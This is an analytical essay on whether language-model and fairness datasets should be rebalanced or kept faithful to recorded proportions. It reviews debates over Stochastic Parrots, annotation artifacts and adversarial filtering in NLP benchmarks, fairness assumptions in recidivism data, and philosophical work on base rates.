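Goldberg had read the Stochastic Parrots paper as a set of instructions for language models. In his clarifications of 24 January 2021, he wrote that, on this reading, a good model doesn't repeat the dominant world view in its training data, doesn't produce slurs even if the data contain them, and uses phrases like "both genders" less often than they appear in the data. He allowed that the paper could also be read as a list of things a careful user should know about before deciding whether to accept them. Anyone who read it that way,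 he wrote, probably agreed with most of what he had said.

Several commenters did read it that way. DeNeutoy noted that much of the passage on harms is conditional, describing the risks that follow if a model's text reaches the public. deving09 said that the paper never makes the proposals Goldberg attacks and that its authors had raised many of the same objections themselves, citing Jo and Gebru's work on archives. The milder reading fits the passage on harms better, but the paper as a whole goes beyond advice to users, since it also recommends that developers select their data deliberately.

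The most probing criticism came in March from a commenter called MadamePratolungo. She argued that Goldberg's contrast between "the data as it is" and "the world as we believe it should be" treats the part of the internet that software can scrape as if it were the world. Bender and colleagues had argued at length that this part doesn't represent the world, and Goldberg hadn't disputed that.

He replied on 8 April that he had chosen the words on purpose and had never meant that the data reflect the world, however much data there might be. Text from Reddit reflects how people use language on Reddit, and whether a model should imitate it depends on what the model is for. Historians and sociologists had told him they would be very interested in a model that kept all the biases of its source. He conceded that current models probably don't reflect even their own training data accurately, because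 they over-represent common events, under-represent rare ones and can amplify bias. He said this should be fixed.

This reply leaves little support for the slogan that a model should show "the world as it is". To justify it, someone would have to show that people's language reflects the world, that the dataset reflects people's language, and that the model reflects the dataset. Goldberg doesn't assert either of the first two for web text, and he concedes that the third is probably false of existing models. He defends the goal of making a model faithful to a particular corpus. That goal is reasonable, but a company can't use it to excuse what its chatbot tells people about women doctors.

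A model can exaggerate the patterns in its training text, which could mislead even the historian. Suppose doctors are "he" in 60% of the relevant sentences in one newspaper and 70% in another, and models trained on them produce "he" 75% and 90% of the time. The historian would rank the newspapers correctly but overestimate the gap between them by half. To make the models match the newspapers, a developer might have to give rare cases more weight during training, which is a form of rebalancing.

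MadamePratolungo responded that nobody would object to an accurate model of Reddit for an anthropologist of Reddit, or for a screenwriter who wanted typical Reddit dialogue, but she was concerned about everyone else. GPT-3 associated Muslims with terrorism and violence, although the great majority of the world's roughly two billion Muslims aren't violent. She asked what other use could justify a text generator that misinforms people about them. She also asked whether Goldberg was against curating and documenting datasets. He didn't answer in the thread, but his endorsement of the paper's chapter on training data suggests that he wasn't.

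He could have repeated that developers should correct such associations in the application. That works well for the moderation tool and the screenwriter's assistant, which have specific purposes. A general-purpose text generator has no narrower application in which to make the correction, so the company that offers it has to deal with the problem for all users at once. It could still use a filter, but it could not decide case by case.

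Roman Werpachowski argued that October that large datasets are better at capturing small minorities. Germany has about 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority, so a random sample of 1,000 residents would contain fewer than one on average. A small dataset will probably miss their problems, such as difficulty getting credit. Collectors could deliberately seek out Sorbs, as Jo and Gebru would recommend, but only if they already knew that Sorbs were missing. Werpachowski also warned that curation can replace the bias of a random process with the researcher's own, since someone who thinks Reddit is trash will take very little from it.

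Rogers calls Goldberg's argument "completely valid" and presents her response as an elaboration of it. She writes that in linguistics and social science, it is uncontroversial that researchers shouldn't manipulate a corpus that represents what they want to study. Someone who studies social bias, for example, should keep the racist comments in the corpus. But researchers need evidence that the corpus does represent its subject, and Rogers thinks getting it would take far more work on data than researchers in language processing usually do.

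She adds that most research in the field aims to build systems that perform a task. Natural proportions may be wrong for these, as in her example of the question-answering system, and developers may want a system that is less racist or sexist than its training text. This seems right, but practical tasks can also require fidelity. A translation system for courts, for example, has to render a witness's slur as a slur. Developers should therefore decide which features of ordinary language to preserve based on the system's specific purpose, not just on whether it is a product or a research tool.

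### Lissack's objections

Michael Lissack's *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* is much harsher than Goldberg's criticism. Lissack describes himself as a philosopher of science, not a computer scientist. He was responding to the draft, so some of his complaints may not apply to the published paper. He discloses that he had publicly said Gebru's departure from Google was appropriate, but insists that his article is only about the paper.

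He considers it a public service that the draft asks whether bigger models are better, questions the field's emphasis on leaderboards, and warns that the public may mistake fluent text for coherent thought. But he complains that it looks like research while arguing for only one side, without stating its assumptions or weighing benefits against harms.

Lissack lists twelve presuppositions that he thinks the argument needs, including that an action is fair only if it also benefits the most marginalised, that microaggressions are a significant harm, that curation can prevent bias, and that there are people qualified to do the curating. He says readers who accept most of the list will find that the paper's conclusions follow, while others will want to discuss trade-offs. The list is useful because the harm argument for curation does depend on how bad one thinks microaggressions are. But some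 items are stronger than the argument requires. A person could want better training data while rejecting the presuppositions that environmental costs can *never* be offset and that methods whose workings nobody can explain are inferior under all circumstances.

In reply to the charge of advocacy, Rogers quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian as saying that "papers advocate for specific research agendas all the time". She adds that a whole subfield works to reduce bias in language systems, with the same aims, and gets less pushback. Commenting on Goldberg's text, jvasilakes argued that most research on language models assumes bigger is better without saying so, and that only people with a minority view are asked to declare their assumptions. These replies show that critics have applied the standard unevenly, but not that the standard is bad, since papers on larger models could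 state their assumptions too. Lissack weakens his own case by comparing undisclosed advocacy with the work of Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who invented data, because readers can check a one-sided argument against other sources but can't easily detect invented results.

His request for costs and benefits is harder to dismiss. The published paper recommends weighing environmental and financial costs first, and checking whether a project serves the values of the people it affects, but it contains less about what large models are good for. Rogers agrees that decisions about such systems need a cost-benefit analysis. She lists questions it would have to answer, including who gains, who is harmed, and whether those harmed would have any legal recourse, but admits the uncertainty is so great that it is unclear how to start.

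Lissack had built a search tool on curated material, and he thinks curation works well when developers know in advance how people will use a system. Otherwise, he argues, it makes the system worse at handling the unexpected and at picking up faint but important signals. He also fears that a curated model used to monitor discussions among scientists could censor words its curators found unacceptable, which he compares to the treatment of Galileo.

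The example conflicts with Goldberg's argument about slurs. If curators had removed the forbidden words from the training data, the model would be bad at detecting them, and a censor would do better with a model trained on unfiltered data. The threat to scientific discussion comes mainly from the decision to monitor it. Lissack's worry is more plausible for a model that helps people search or write, because material that curators left out may never appear, and users may not notice that it is missing. Rogers, like Bender and colleagues, wants developers to document their choices, which would at least tell users what kinds of material to look for elsewhere.

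## The case against balancing away correlations

Researchers also rebalance language data because models can often answer a dataset's questions without the skill the questions should test. Critics reply that rebalancing removes some patterns a model ought to know.

### Clues left by the question writers

The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) pairs a premise with a hypothesis. A model has to decide whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or can't be true (contradiction). To build it, researchers showed photo captions to paid online workers, who wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on the premise, so the classifier should have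 done little better than chance. It got 67% right, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%.

An easy way for workers to contradict a caption was to write that the people in it were sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. Many of the photos showed dogs, which probably explains why workers wrote about cats when they needed something false. "Sleeping" and "cat" therefore became signals of contradiction. "Nobody" is an even stronger signal. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) reports that the word appears in 2,368 contradictions in the training set and only 13 other examples.

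Researchers call a correlation *spurious* when a model can exploit it but it fails outside the dataset, though they disagree about the exact definition. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation correlates with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. People who want data to match the world therefore have their own reason to object to the proportions in SNLI, which is crowdsourced.

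### Paired images and adversarial filtering

One way to remove a correlation from a dataset is to add examples. In VQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". A model that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time, because people wrote the questions while looking at the pictures and seldom asked about things that weren't there.

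In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) built a second version of the dataset, VQA 2.0, by pairing images. For each question, workers looked at 24 similar photographs and chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Each question therefore has two answers, and a model needs the image to tell which is right. Making "yes" and "no" equally common overall would not have been enough, since a model could still learn that "Is there a clock" nearly always goes with "yes". A model given only the questions scored 48% on the old dataset and 41% on the new one.

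The workers found no suitable partner for 22% of the questions. Sometimes the object was too small, and sometimes the alternative was rare, as with a banana that isn't yellow.

Another remedy is *adversarial filtering*, in which dataset builders use models to find and remove whatever models find easy. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, used it for a test where a model reads a video caption and picks what happens next from four endings. The right ending came from the real caption, and a language model wrote 1,023 wrong ones for each question. The team then repeated three steps:

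1. Split the questions at random into two parts.
2. Train classifiers on one part to tell real endings from generated ones by their style.
3. In the other part, replace wrong endings that the classifiers easily spotted with more convincing ones.

To build the SWAG dataset, Zellers et al. repeatedly replaced machine-generated wrong endings that classifiers could easily detect, stopping when the classifiers did little better than guessing. They also had workers remove generated endings that were actually plausible. People scored 88% on the finished dataset, and the best models scored under 60%.

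BERT soon reached 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that BERT still scored 75% when given only the endings, so the filter must have missed some difference in style between human and machine writing. They built a harder dataset using a better text generator and BERT as the filter, on which BERT scored 47%.

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) removed whole questions instead of replacing wrong answers. Its questions ask which of two people or things a sentence refers to, such as whether the trophy or the suitcase is too large when one won't fit inside the other. Its algorithm, AFLite, turns each question into a vector, trains 64 simple classifiers on random subsets, and has each classifier predict the answers to questions outside its own subset. AFLite discards up to 500 questions that the classifiers get right at least 75% of the time, then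 repeats the process on the rest. This left 12,282 of the 43,972 questions.

The WinoGrande team discarded a question that asks what "them" refers to when a monkey loved balls and ignored blocks because it found "them" exciting. The team counted this as a bias because a model can match the positive word "exciting" to the thing the monkey loved. But knowing that animals play with what excites them is also common sense, which WinoGrande is meant to test.

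### "Competency problems"

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, took the idea behind balancing to its conclusion. They argued that in any task that requires understanding language, *every* correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. The ideal dataset would satisfy

p(y | xᵢ) = 1/|Y|,

where y is a label, xᵢ is the presence of a particular word, and |Y| is the number of labels. SNLI has three labels, so a third of the examples containing "cat" should have each one. They call a task with this property a *competency problem*.

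Their main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually goes with praise, but a competent speaker knows that a reviewer can write "not amazing" or use the word sarcastically, and wouldn't judge a review on that word alone. They think meaning lies in how words combine, so a model that relies on single words has learned about reviewers' habits rather than about language. They accept that the habit is useful to anyone who only wants to sort reviews. They are mainly concerned with testing whether a machine understands, and say only that such data are "presumably" needed for training too.

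They also show that collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose a perfectly balanced source supplies the examples, but writers reject a negative example containing "amazing" with probability r. The share of positive examples among those with "amazing" is then 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the share is 67%, however many examples the writers produce. Larger datasets also make small imbalances easier to detect, and presumably easier for models to learn. The test statistic for a task with two labels is

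z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n),

where p̂ is the observed share and n the number of examples with the word. A share of 52% gives a z of 0.4 with 100 examples, which could easily be chance, and 4 with 10,000, which almost certainly isn't. In SNLI, even words like "for" and "to" turned out to be related to the label.

Gardner and colleagues, though, found filtering unsatisfying because it throws out a whole example over one word. They suggested preventing the problem, for instance by prompting writers with pictures instead of text.

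### Too little balancing and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) replied in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing single words does not remove all shortcuts, and that going further eventually removes what the model should learn. They illustrated the first point with a training set of four phrases.

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
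| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model could label all four phrases correctly by learning what the words mean, but it could also memorise the phrases. If it memorises "very good" as positive, it will misjudge "not very good". It will also have to guess at "good" on its own, because it has learned nothing about single words.

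The same thing can happen in real datasets. Serrano and colleagues reweighted the examples in SNLI and two other datasets so that thousands of words each appeared more evenly across the labels. Models trained on the reweighted data were somewhat less biased, but were still clearly more accurate when a word appeared with its usual label. The reweighting had also strengthened the links between word pairs and labels, so a model could use those to recover the old shortcuts.

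Schwartz and Stanovsky's second example shows the danger of also balancing pairs. It uses a rule called XOR, in which the answer is 1 if two digits differ and 0 if they match.

| Original input | Answer | Added input | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | \* 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | \* 0 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | \* 1 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | \* 1 1 | 1 |

In the original set, neither digit alone predicts the answer, but the pair determines it. The added inputs balance the pairs, so that "0 1" occurs once with each answer. Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that a model can no longer learn the rule linking pairs to answers.

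This isn't quite right, because a model that looks at all three symbols can still work out that the asterisk reverses the answer. To remove that clue, a developer would have to balance triples too. But the general argument still holds. If every combination is balanced, up to the length of the longest text, every text appears equally often with each label and a model has nothing left to learn.

No dataset builder goes that far, and Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove the shortcuts and keep the meaning. Filtering has a more practical problem, which is that it discards questions a model can answer, whether the model used a shortcut or understood the question. The better the model, the more good questions the builders will lose. Gururangan and colleagues had already observed that SNLI's easy examples contain real knowledge, such as that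 a dog is an animal. They also warned that deleting every contradiction with the word "no" would turn "no" into a sign of the other two labels.

### Defaults as knowledge

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that balancing would be undesirable even if it worked. Speakers leave most of what they mean unsaid, and listeners fill the gaps with default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift or that an elephant is taller than a zebra. Each default has exceptions, such as an unwanted gift, but someone who hears only that Anna got a present should assume she was pleased. A dataset in which recipients were unhappy half the time would teach a model not to make that assumption.

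Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that models also need defaults about facts. In 2022, a system that was asked who the US president was should have answered Joe Biden, unless the context pointed to another year or to a television series. That default has since gone out of date, which shows why a model also needs to notice context. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept this, and mention that people often mistake a country's largest city for its capital. They think a model should sometimes ask for more information or decline to answer.

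This is a strong argument against balancing everything a model learns from. It is weaker against balancing one task's training set, since a model may already know from pretraining that people like gifts. Even then, training on balanced examples could discourage the model from using that knowledge. The argument is also weak against a balanced *test*, because a test maker who wants to know whether a model understands "not" can reasonably choose sentences in which the default gives the wrong answer.

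Schwartz and Stanovsky concede that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and help models cope with new data. They cite *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020), which used the filtering algorithm AFLite to cut SNLI's training set to a third. The paper then tested models on sentence pairs where the hypothesis repeats words from the premise but doesn't follow from it. On one type of pair, accuracy was 28% after training on all of SNLI, 20% with a random third and 46% with the filtered third. On questions that needed world knowledge, however, the random third did slightly better, at 56% against 54%.

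They also make an exception for social stereotypes. They say developers have good reason to stop a model from learning a default in these cases, though balancing will again be only a partial remedy.

### Which correlations are spurious?

Part of the disagreement is about what makes a correlation spurious. Schwartz and Stanovsky find three definitions in the literature. A correlation may be spurious because there is no real reason for it, because it doesn't hold in new contexts, or simply because it links a single word to a label, which is the definition Gardner and colleagues use. "Cat" as a sign of contradiction is spurious under all three. "Amazing" as a sign of praise clearly fits only the last, since there is a good reason for the correlation and it usually holds.

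Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, proposed looking at causes to decide which correlations to remove. Suppose that 40% of a set of restaurant reviews praise pizza, 40% criticise sushi, 10% criticise pizza and 10% praise sushi. Then 80% of the reviews that mention pizza are positive. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the review positive, whereas replacing "delicious" with "greasy" makes it negative. The correlation between "pizza" and praise depends on what these reviewers happen to like and could reverse elsewhere, so it is the one to remove.

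Correlations alone can't identify these cases. In Schwartz and Stanovsky's four phrases, "good" has no correlation with the label, yet changing it to "bad" reverses the sentiment every time. Eisenstein shows that in a simple model of reviews, words like "delicious" and "not" would both be uninformative only if reviewers used negation exactly half the time, in both praise and criticism, which is true of almost no natural text. He concludes that researchers need knowledge of the task to decide which correlations are a threat.

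Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a similar distinction using two probabilities. A word's *necessity* is the probability that replacing it would change the label, and its *sufficiency* is the probability that adding it would produce the label. Both are low for "Spielberg" in a film review. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction but seldom sufficient. They count any feature that isn't fully sufficient as spurious, and admit that this may cover every word in the language. For balancing, the important distinction is between irrelevant features, like "Spielberg", and necessary ones, like "not".

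They tested this on another inference dataset. Their irrelevant feature was "!!" added to the end of some hypotheses, and their necessary feature was the overlap in wording between premise and hypothesis. They balanced the labels within each group of examples, trained models on one group and tested them on the other. The exclamation marks made little difference. But models trained on pairs with high overlap did badly on pairs with low overlap, even though overlap did not predict the label in training. The two groups required different skills, such as recognising that "whole week" means "entire week" or knowing that northern Canada is cold.

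So balancing works well against irrelevant features, but when a feature is necessary, the model also needs enough examples of the harder combinations. Schwartz and Stanovsky likewise recommend adding text with negation, sarcasm and metaphor. Their objection is therefore to evening out labels, not to rebalancing in general.

### From training sets to test sets

Schwartz and Stanovsky described an arms race in which dataset builders filtered a dataset, larger models solved it within a year or two, and builders filtered the next one more aggressively. The best scores rose from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande. These models had been *fine-tuned*, meaning trained further on thousands of examples from the same dataset. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) mentions a system that scored 91% on WinoGrande "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning".

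Schwartz and Stanovsky suggested doing without large training sets for tasks on which models were already close to human scores. A developer can instead put a few examples in the prompt, or none, and leave the model unchanged. The model then has little opportunity to learn that mentions of cats signal contradiction in SNLI, although it may have picked up other spurious correlations in pretraining. Joshi and colleagues were also hopeful about this approach.

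Developers of general-purpose models have since largely adopted it for testing and have kept some of the filtered datasets as tests. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that developers still often evaluate new models on WinoGrande, and lists a score of 87.5% for GPT-4 with a few examples in the prompt. Filtering a task's training set matters less when nobody trains on it, but a test can still contain shortcuts.

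Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, apply the old technique to tests for models that process images and video. They split a test's questions into five parts, train a language model on the text of four, and see how well it answers the fifth without the images or video. Rotating the parts gives every question a score for how easily a model can answer it blind. VSI-Bench tests spatial reasoning about videos, and more than half of its counting questions had the answer "2". This training raised the blind model's score on VSI-Bench by 17.9 points.

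On MMMU, a test of academic subjects, the same training did not improve performance. Yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52% of the test's multiple-choice questions without the images, presumably from what it already knew. Brown and colleagues thus distinguish patterns in a test from knowledge of the world, much as Schwartz and Stanovsky wanted. They still count both as shortcuts, because these tests are meant to measure whether a model can use what it sees.

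They then removed 54% of VSI-Bench's questions, using hand-written rules to find the ones that were easy to guess. A model fine-tuned on similar questions had scored 57.1 with the videos and 44.7 without them. On the remaining questions, it scored 48.7 with the videos and 32.0 without them, so the advantage from seeing the videos grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left the advantage at 12.4.

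Some of the rules removed questions that a model could answer from real regularities, such as those about objects close to the typical size for their kind. Dishwashers barely vary in size, so a model can estimate one's size without visual input, and that knowledge would be useful to a household robot. Brown and colleagues leave test designers to decide whether to rewrite such questions, add more unusual objects or accept the bias. They released their reduced version of VSI-Bench as a separate test, not a replacement.

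## Whether recorded data can be a neutral picture of the world

People who object to rebalancing usually assume that the original proportions record something real. Anyone can check that an elephant is taller than a zebra, but facts about social groups are often harder to check. A court that wants to know who will commit another crime, for example, only has records of the people who were caught. If those records are lopsided, a dataset that copies them faithfully is lopsided too, and changing its proportions might make it more accurate.

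### The quality, the record and the decision

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish three things that people often confuse. The *construct space* contains the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as a college applicant's intelligence or perseverance. The *observed space* contains measurements, such as an IQ score or survey answers. The *decision space* contains outcomes, such as admission or rejection. An algorithm can use only the measurements. Whether its decisions suit people's real qualities depends on how well the measurements reflect those qualities, and nobody can check that from the measurements alone.

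People therefore have to make an assumption. One option is "what you see is what you get", which means that the measurements preserve the real differences between people. If d is the distance between two people's true qualities and d̂ the distance between their measurements, then

|d − d̂| ≤ ε

for every pair of people, where ε is a small number like 0.01. An admissions office that makes this assumption trusts grades and test scores to compare applicants' abilities correctly.

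The other option is to assume "we're all equal", meaning that the quality being measured has almost the same distribution in every group. Under that assumption, if test scores differ between groups, the test must be at fault. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, a US admissions test, work differently for African American students. They call it *structural bias* when measurement distorts the differences between groups more than the differences within them. This is a kind of statistical bias, and it can exist alongside real group differences.

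"We're all equal" can be a belief or a choice. A college might believe that rich and poor applicants are equally able, or it might accept that they differ in ability at 18 because they went to different schools, and decide not to hold that against anyone. Friedler and colleagues use a single axiom for both because the mathematics is the same, but evidence could refute only the belief. A developer who rebalances a dataset because of the belief is trying to correct the data, while one who does so by choice is setting a policy and shouldn't describe the result as more accurate.

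Whether data are accurate also depends on what they are meant to measure. A test score could be a good measure of what applicants can do now and a poor measure of their potential at birth, so the same scores could be accurate for one college's purposes and misleading for another's.

### One set of records, several possible truths

*Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) applies this model to software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The court wants to know about actual reoffending, but developers train the software on recorded reoffending. The two can differ, and the paper cites evidence that police arrest black Americans at a higher rate than white Americans for the same crime.

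Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people each, and 300 people in each group reoffend once. The police record 60% of the offences in group A and 40% of those in group B. The records show 180 reoffenders in group A and 120 in group B, or 18% and 12%. A model that learns from these records will treat group A as one and a half times as risky as group B, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

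Rebalancing the data so that both groups have the same rate would remove this false difference. Someone who knew the recording rates could also count each recorded offence in group A 1.67 times and each one in group B 2.5 times, which gives the correct total of 300 for each group. Neither method would identify the reoffenders who were never recorded, so the data would still list 120 of them in group A and 180 in group B as not having reoffended.

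But different true offence rates could have produced the same records, because a recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of offences that the police record.

| Share of offences recorded (A, B) | True reoffending rate (A, B) | Effect of giving both groups the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% | 30%, 30% | Removes a false difference |
| 100%, 100% | 18%, 12% | Hides a real difference |
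| 50%, 50% | 36%, 24% | Hides a real difference that is twice as large |
| 90%, 30% | 20%, 40% | Hides that group B has the higher rate |

All four rows lead to recorded rates of 18% and 12%. Collecting more records of the same kind would only make those two figures more precise. To find out which row is true, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on the police noticing an offence. They could survey people anonymously about their own offences, or ask people about crimes they have suffered, including those they never reported. For some offences, they could use random checks, such as breath-testing every tenth driver. These sources have their own errors, since people lie and forget, but the errors are unlikely to match those of arrest records exactly.

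Arrest data can reflect actual behaviour more closely for some offences than for others. In the United States, Black people use illegal drugs at about the same rate as other people, but police arrest them for it more often. For homicide, Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, reports that in the mid-1990s, Black arrest rates were more than ten times white rates in 23 of the 80 largest US cities. She accepts that arrests exaggerate racial differences in crime, but writes that even the strongest critics of the police generally agree that there are real differences, which she attributes to the country's history of racial injustice. A developer who applied either "we're all equal" or "what you see is what you get" to all crime data would probably be wrong about some of it.

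Text has the same problem. A headcount of doctors can show whether a dataset has the right share of men among them, but there is no similar count for checking many things people write about groups, such as how honest or friendly they are.

### What each assumption implies for a model

Yeom and Tschantz worked out which tests of a model make sense under each assumption. They wanted to prevent *disparity amplification*, in which a model's outputs differ between groups by more than the true quality does. This is not the same as bias amplification, which is relative to the training data. For a yes-or-no prediction, disparity amplification means that

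|P(Ŷ=1 | A) − P(Ŷ=1 | B)| > |P(Y′=1 | A) − P(Y′=1 | B)|,

where Ŷ is the model's prediction and Y′ is whether the person really reoffends.

A model satisfies *demographic parity* if it flags the same share of people in each group. The left side is then zero, so there can be no amplification. A perfect model would pass this test if the groups' true rates were equal. If the rates differ, a model that passes can have an average accuracy across the two groups of at most 1 minus half the true gap, which is 94% when the true rates are 36% and 24%.

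*Equalised odds* compares the model with the records. Among people with a recorded offence, the model must flag the same share in each group, and likewise among people without one. This prevents the model from amplifying disparities if the records are accurate, but may not if they are inaccurate. A model that reproduced the records exactly would meet this requirement, but would flag 18% of group A and 12% of group B even if both groups reoffended at 30%.

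*Predictive parity* requires people with the same prediction to have the same recorded reoffending rate in both groups. Yeom and Tschantz prove that a model can meet this requirement while flagging nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other.

They think neither simple assumption is likely to hold in practice, so they also introduce a number α, between 0 and 1, for the share of the recorded gap that is real. If half of the six-point gap between the groups is real, α is 0.5, and the model's outputs may differ by up to three points. This is more realistic, but someone still has to estimate α from outside evidence. The range is also too narrow, because records that miss the same share of offences in every group can make the gap look smaller than it is. If the police record half of all offences in both groups, the true gap is 12 points and α would have to be 2.

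Friedler and colleagues show that when two groups really differ and measurement exaggerates the difference, giving both groups the same decisions is unfair to the group that does better, but following the measurements is unfair to the other group.

### Whether every dataset has a standpoint

Some critics doubt that there is any neutral picture to recover. Waseem, Lulz and colleagues (2021), in *Disembodied Machine Learning*, argue that people's position in society affects the data they make, through their choice of sources, sampling method, labelling instructions and labellers. The paper borrows the term "God trick" from Donna Haraway, a feminist scholar of science, who used it for presenting a view from one position as if it came from none.

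Translation systems tend to turn the English "doctor" into the German "Arzt", which is masculine, and "nurse" into the feminine "Krankenschwester". Either translation may be right in a particular text, but most training methods assume that each text has a single correct answer. In one dataset of offensive language, the labels treated almost every use of the n-word as offensive, which Waseem and colleagues attribute to a white perspective that misses the word's other meanings in African American communities. They find the same problem in basic tools such as the standard list of English word classes, which comes from a collection called the Penn Treebank and rests on a linguistic theory based on particular kinds of English.

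They conclude that removing bias is nearly impossible, and that a system presented as unbiased may do more harm by hiding whose view it reflects. They also doubt that adding data will help unless developers ask whom the data represent. *The African Woman is Rhythmic and Soulful* (2024) repeats this warning in a study of text written by language models.

The argument is convincing about how people make datasets, and Rogers reached a similar conclusion about curation. But it doesn't follow that every dataset is equally accurate. Waseem and colleagues say that the list of word classes suits some kinds of English better than others, which a linguist could test by counting the words in each variety that don't fit. Part of their complaint about the n-word is also that the labels misreport what speakers meant. Both criticisms depend on some records being more accurate than others.

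Someone has to decide whether to count retired surgeons and trainees as doctors, and values may affect that decision. Once it is made, there is a correct figure for the share of doctors who are women.

Some labels have no correct answer of this kind. Whether a text is difficult depends on the reader, and dyslexic readers may struggle with different sentences from people learning the language. A dataset can still accurately record what a stated group of readers found difficult, but it becomes misleading when its makers present that group's judgements as everybody's.

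A dataset with equal numbers of men and women doctors also reflects a standpoint, and its makers would be performing the God trick (claiming to see from no particular position) if they called it unbiased. Waseem and colleagues regard the choice of whose experiences to include as political and want developers to think about it, but they don't recommend any proportions.

### Accurate figures that mislead

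Even a correct statistic can lead to false conclusions. *Beyond accuracy* (Munton 2019) distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its *projectability*, which is whether people can legitimately extend it to new cases. The Hear This Idea interview *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines* gives the example of Dalmatians. A high proportion of them are infertile because their owners have them spayed. If you knew only the statistic, you might tell a friend not to bother having her Dalmatian spayed, which would be bad advice even though the statistic is accurate.

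People make similar mistakes about social groups. Men outnumber women in engineering, but we can't infer from that how many women would choose it if nobody expected them to do something else. The opposite mistake is to assume that every difference comes from social expectations. Hear This Idea points out that old people would still sprint more slowly than young people even if nobody expected them to.

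Suppose the police record every offence, so that the reoffending rates of 18% and 12% are correct. If group A's rate is higher because fewer of its members find work after prison, a jobs programme might bring it down to 12%. A court that treated 18% as a permanent trait of the group would then overestimate the risk of reoffending for members in the programme. Anyone who uses statistics to design a policy faces this difficulty, because the policy changes the conditions under which the figures were collected.

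So accuracy isn't enough, but equal proportions wouldn't solve this problem either, because a dataset that gave both groups the same rate would contain no more information about jobs than the original. It would probably be more useful to add data from places where ex-prisoners have found work, or text that explains why the rates differ.

Munton (2023) argues in *Lost in (Modal) Space* that there can be good reasons, based on knowledge alone, to neglect base rates. Believing in proportion to the evidence helps people learn about the world as it is, but may prevent them from learning how it could be. The argument assumes that people learn what is possible from experience. Munton's related talk, *Base rate neglect in the service of modal knowledge*, discusses how children's books represent minorities.

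Suppose one engineer in 50 is a woman, and children's books match that proportion. A child who reads 20 books, each about a different engineer, has about a two in three chance of never encountering a woman. Books with more women engineers would help the child learn that women can do the job. This is a good argument for including unusual cases, but it doesn't require equal numbers. A child who assumed those books showed the real proportion would also overestimate how many engineers are women.

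### The cost of ignoring base rates

Gendler uses an example from a CIA training text to show the error that comes from ignoring proportions. A US pilot reports that a Cambodian jet attacked his plane in an area where 85% of the jets are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. In a test with equal numbers of each, he had identified 80% correctly. Out of 100 jets in the area, he would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. The probability that the attacker was Cambodian is therefore 12/29, or 41%, although most people think the pilot is probably right because of his test result.

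She argues that people who reject racial inequality but live in an unequal society face a similar problem. They can ignore accurate information about racial groups, which makes their reasoning worse, or they can absorb it and then have to suppress the associations it creates. She cites experiments in which white students did worse on a test of mental control after talking to a black student than after talking to a white one. Software doesn't have that kind of fatigue, but it can still lose information, because a model trained on rebalanced data may not learn base rates it needs.

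Base rates are easy to misuse, however. In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin, one of the few black members of the Cosmos Club in Washington, was hosting a dinner there when a woman handed him her coat check. Nearly all the attendants were black, so her guess fitted the base rate. But Franklin recalled that every attendant wore a uniform and he did not, so the probability that he was an attendant was zero, no matter how many of the black men at the club worked there. Gendler suggests that the base rate may have been high enough to make the woman's assumption rational despite his suit, but this seems too generous to her.

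Several philosophers have challenged the dilemma. *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias* (2017) uses psychological research to argue that avoiding automatic stereotypes is often best for both knowledge and ethics. Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, considers someone who concludes that Jones is a janitor because most Salvadoreans at a school are. She argues that accepting this conclusion is unjustified, even if it is probable, because of the harm a mistake could do. Madva, in *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias*, proposes that people keep their knowledge of society but regulate when it comes to mind. Caliskan's team similarly proposes leaving a system's representation of language unchanged and controlling how the system uses it.

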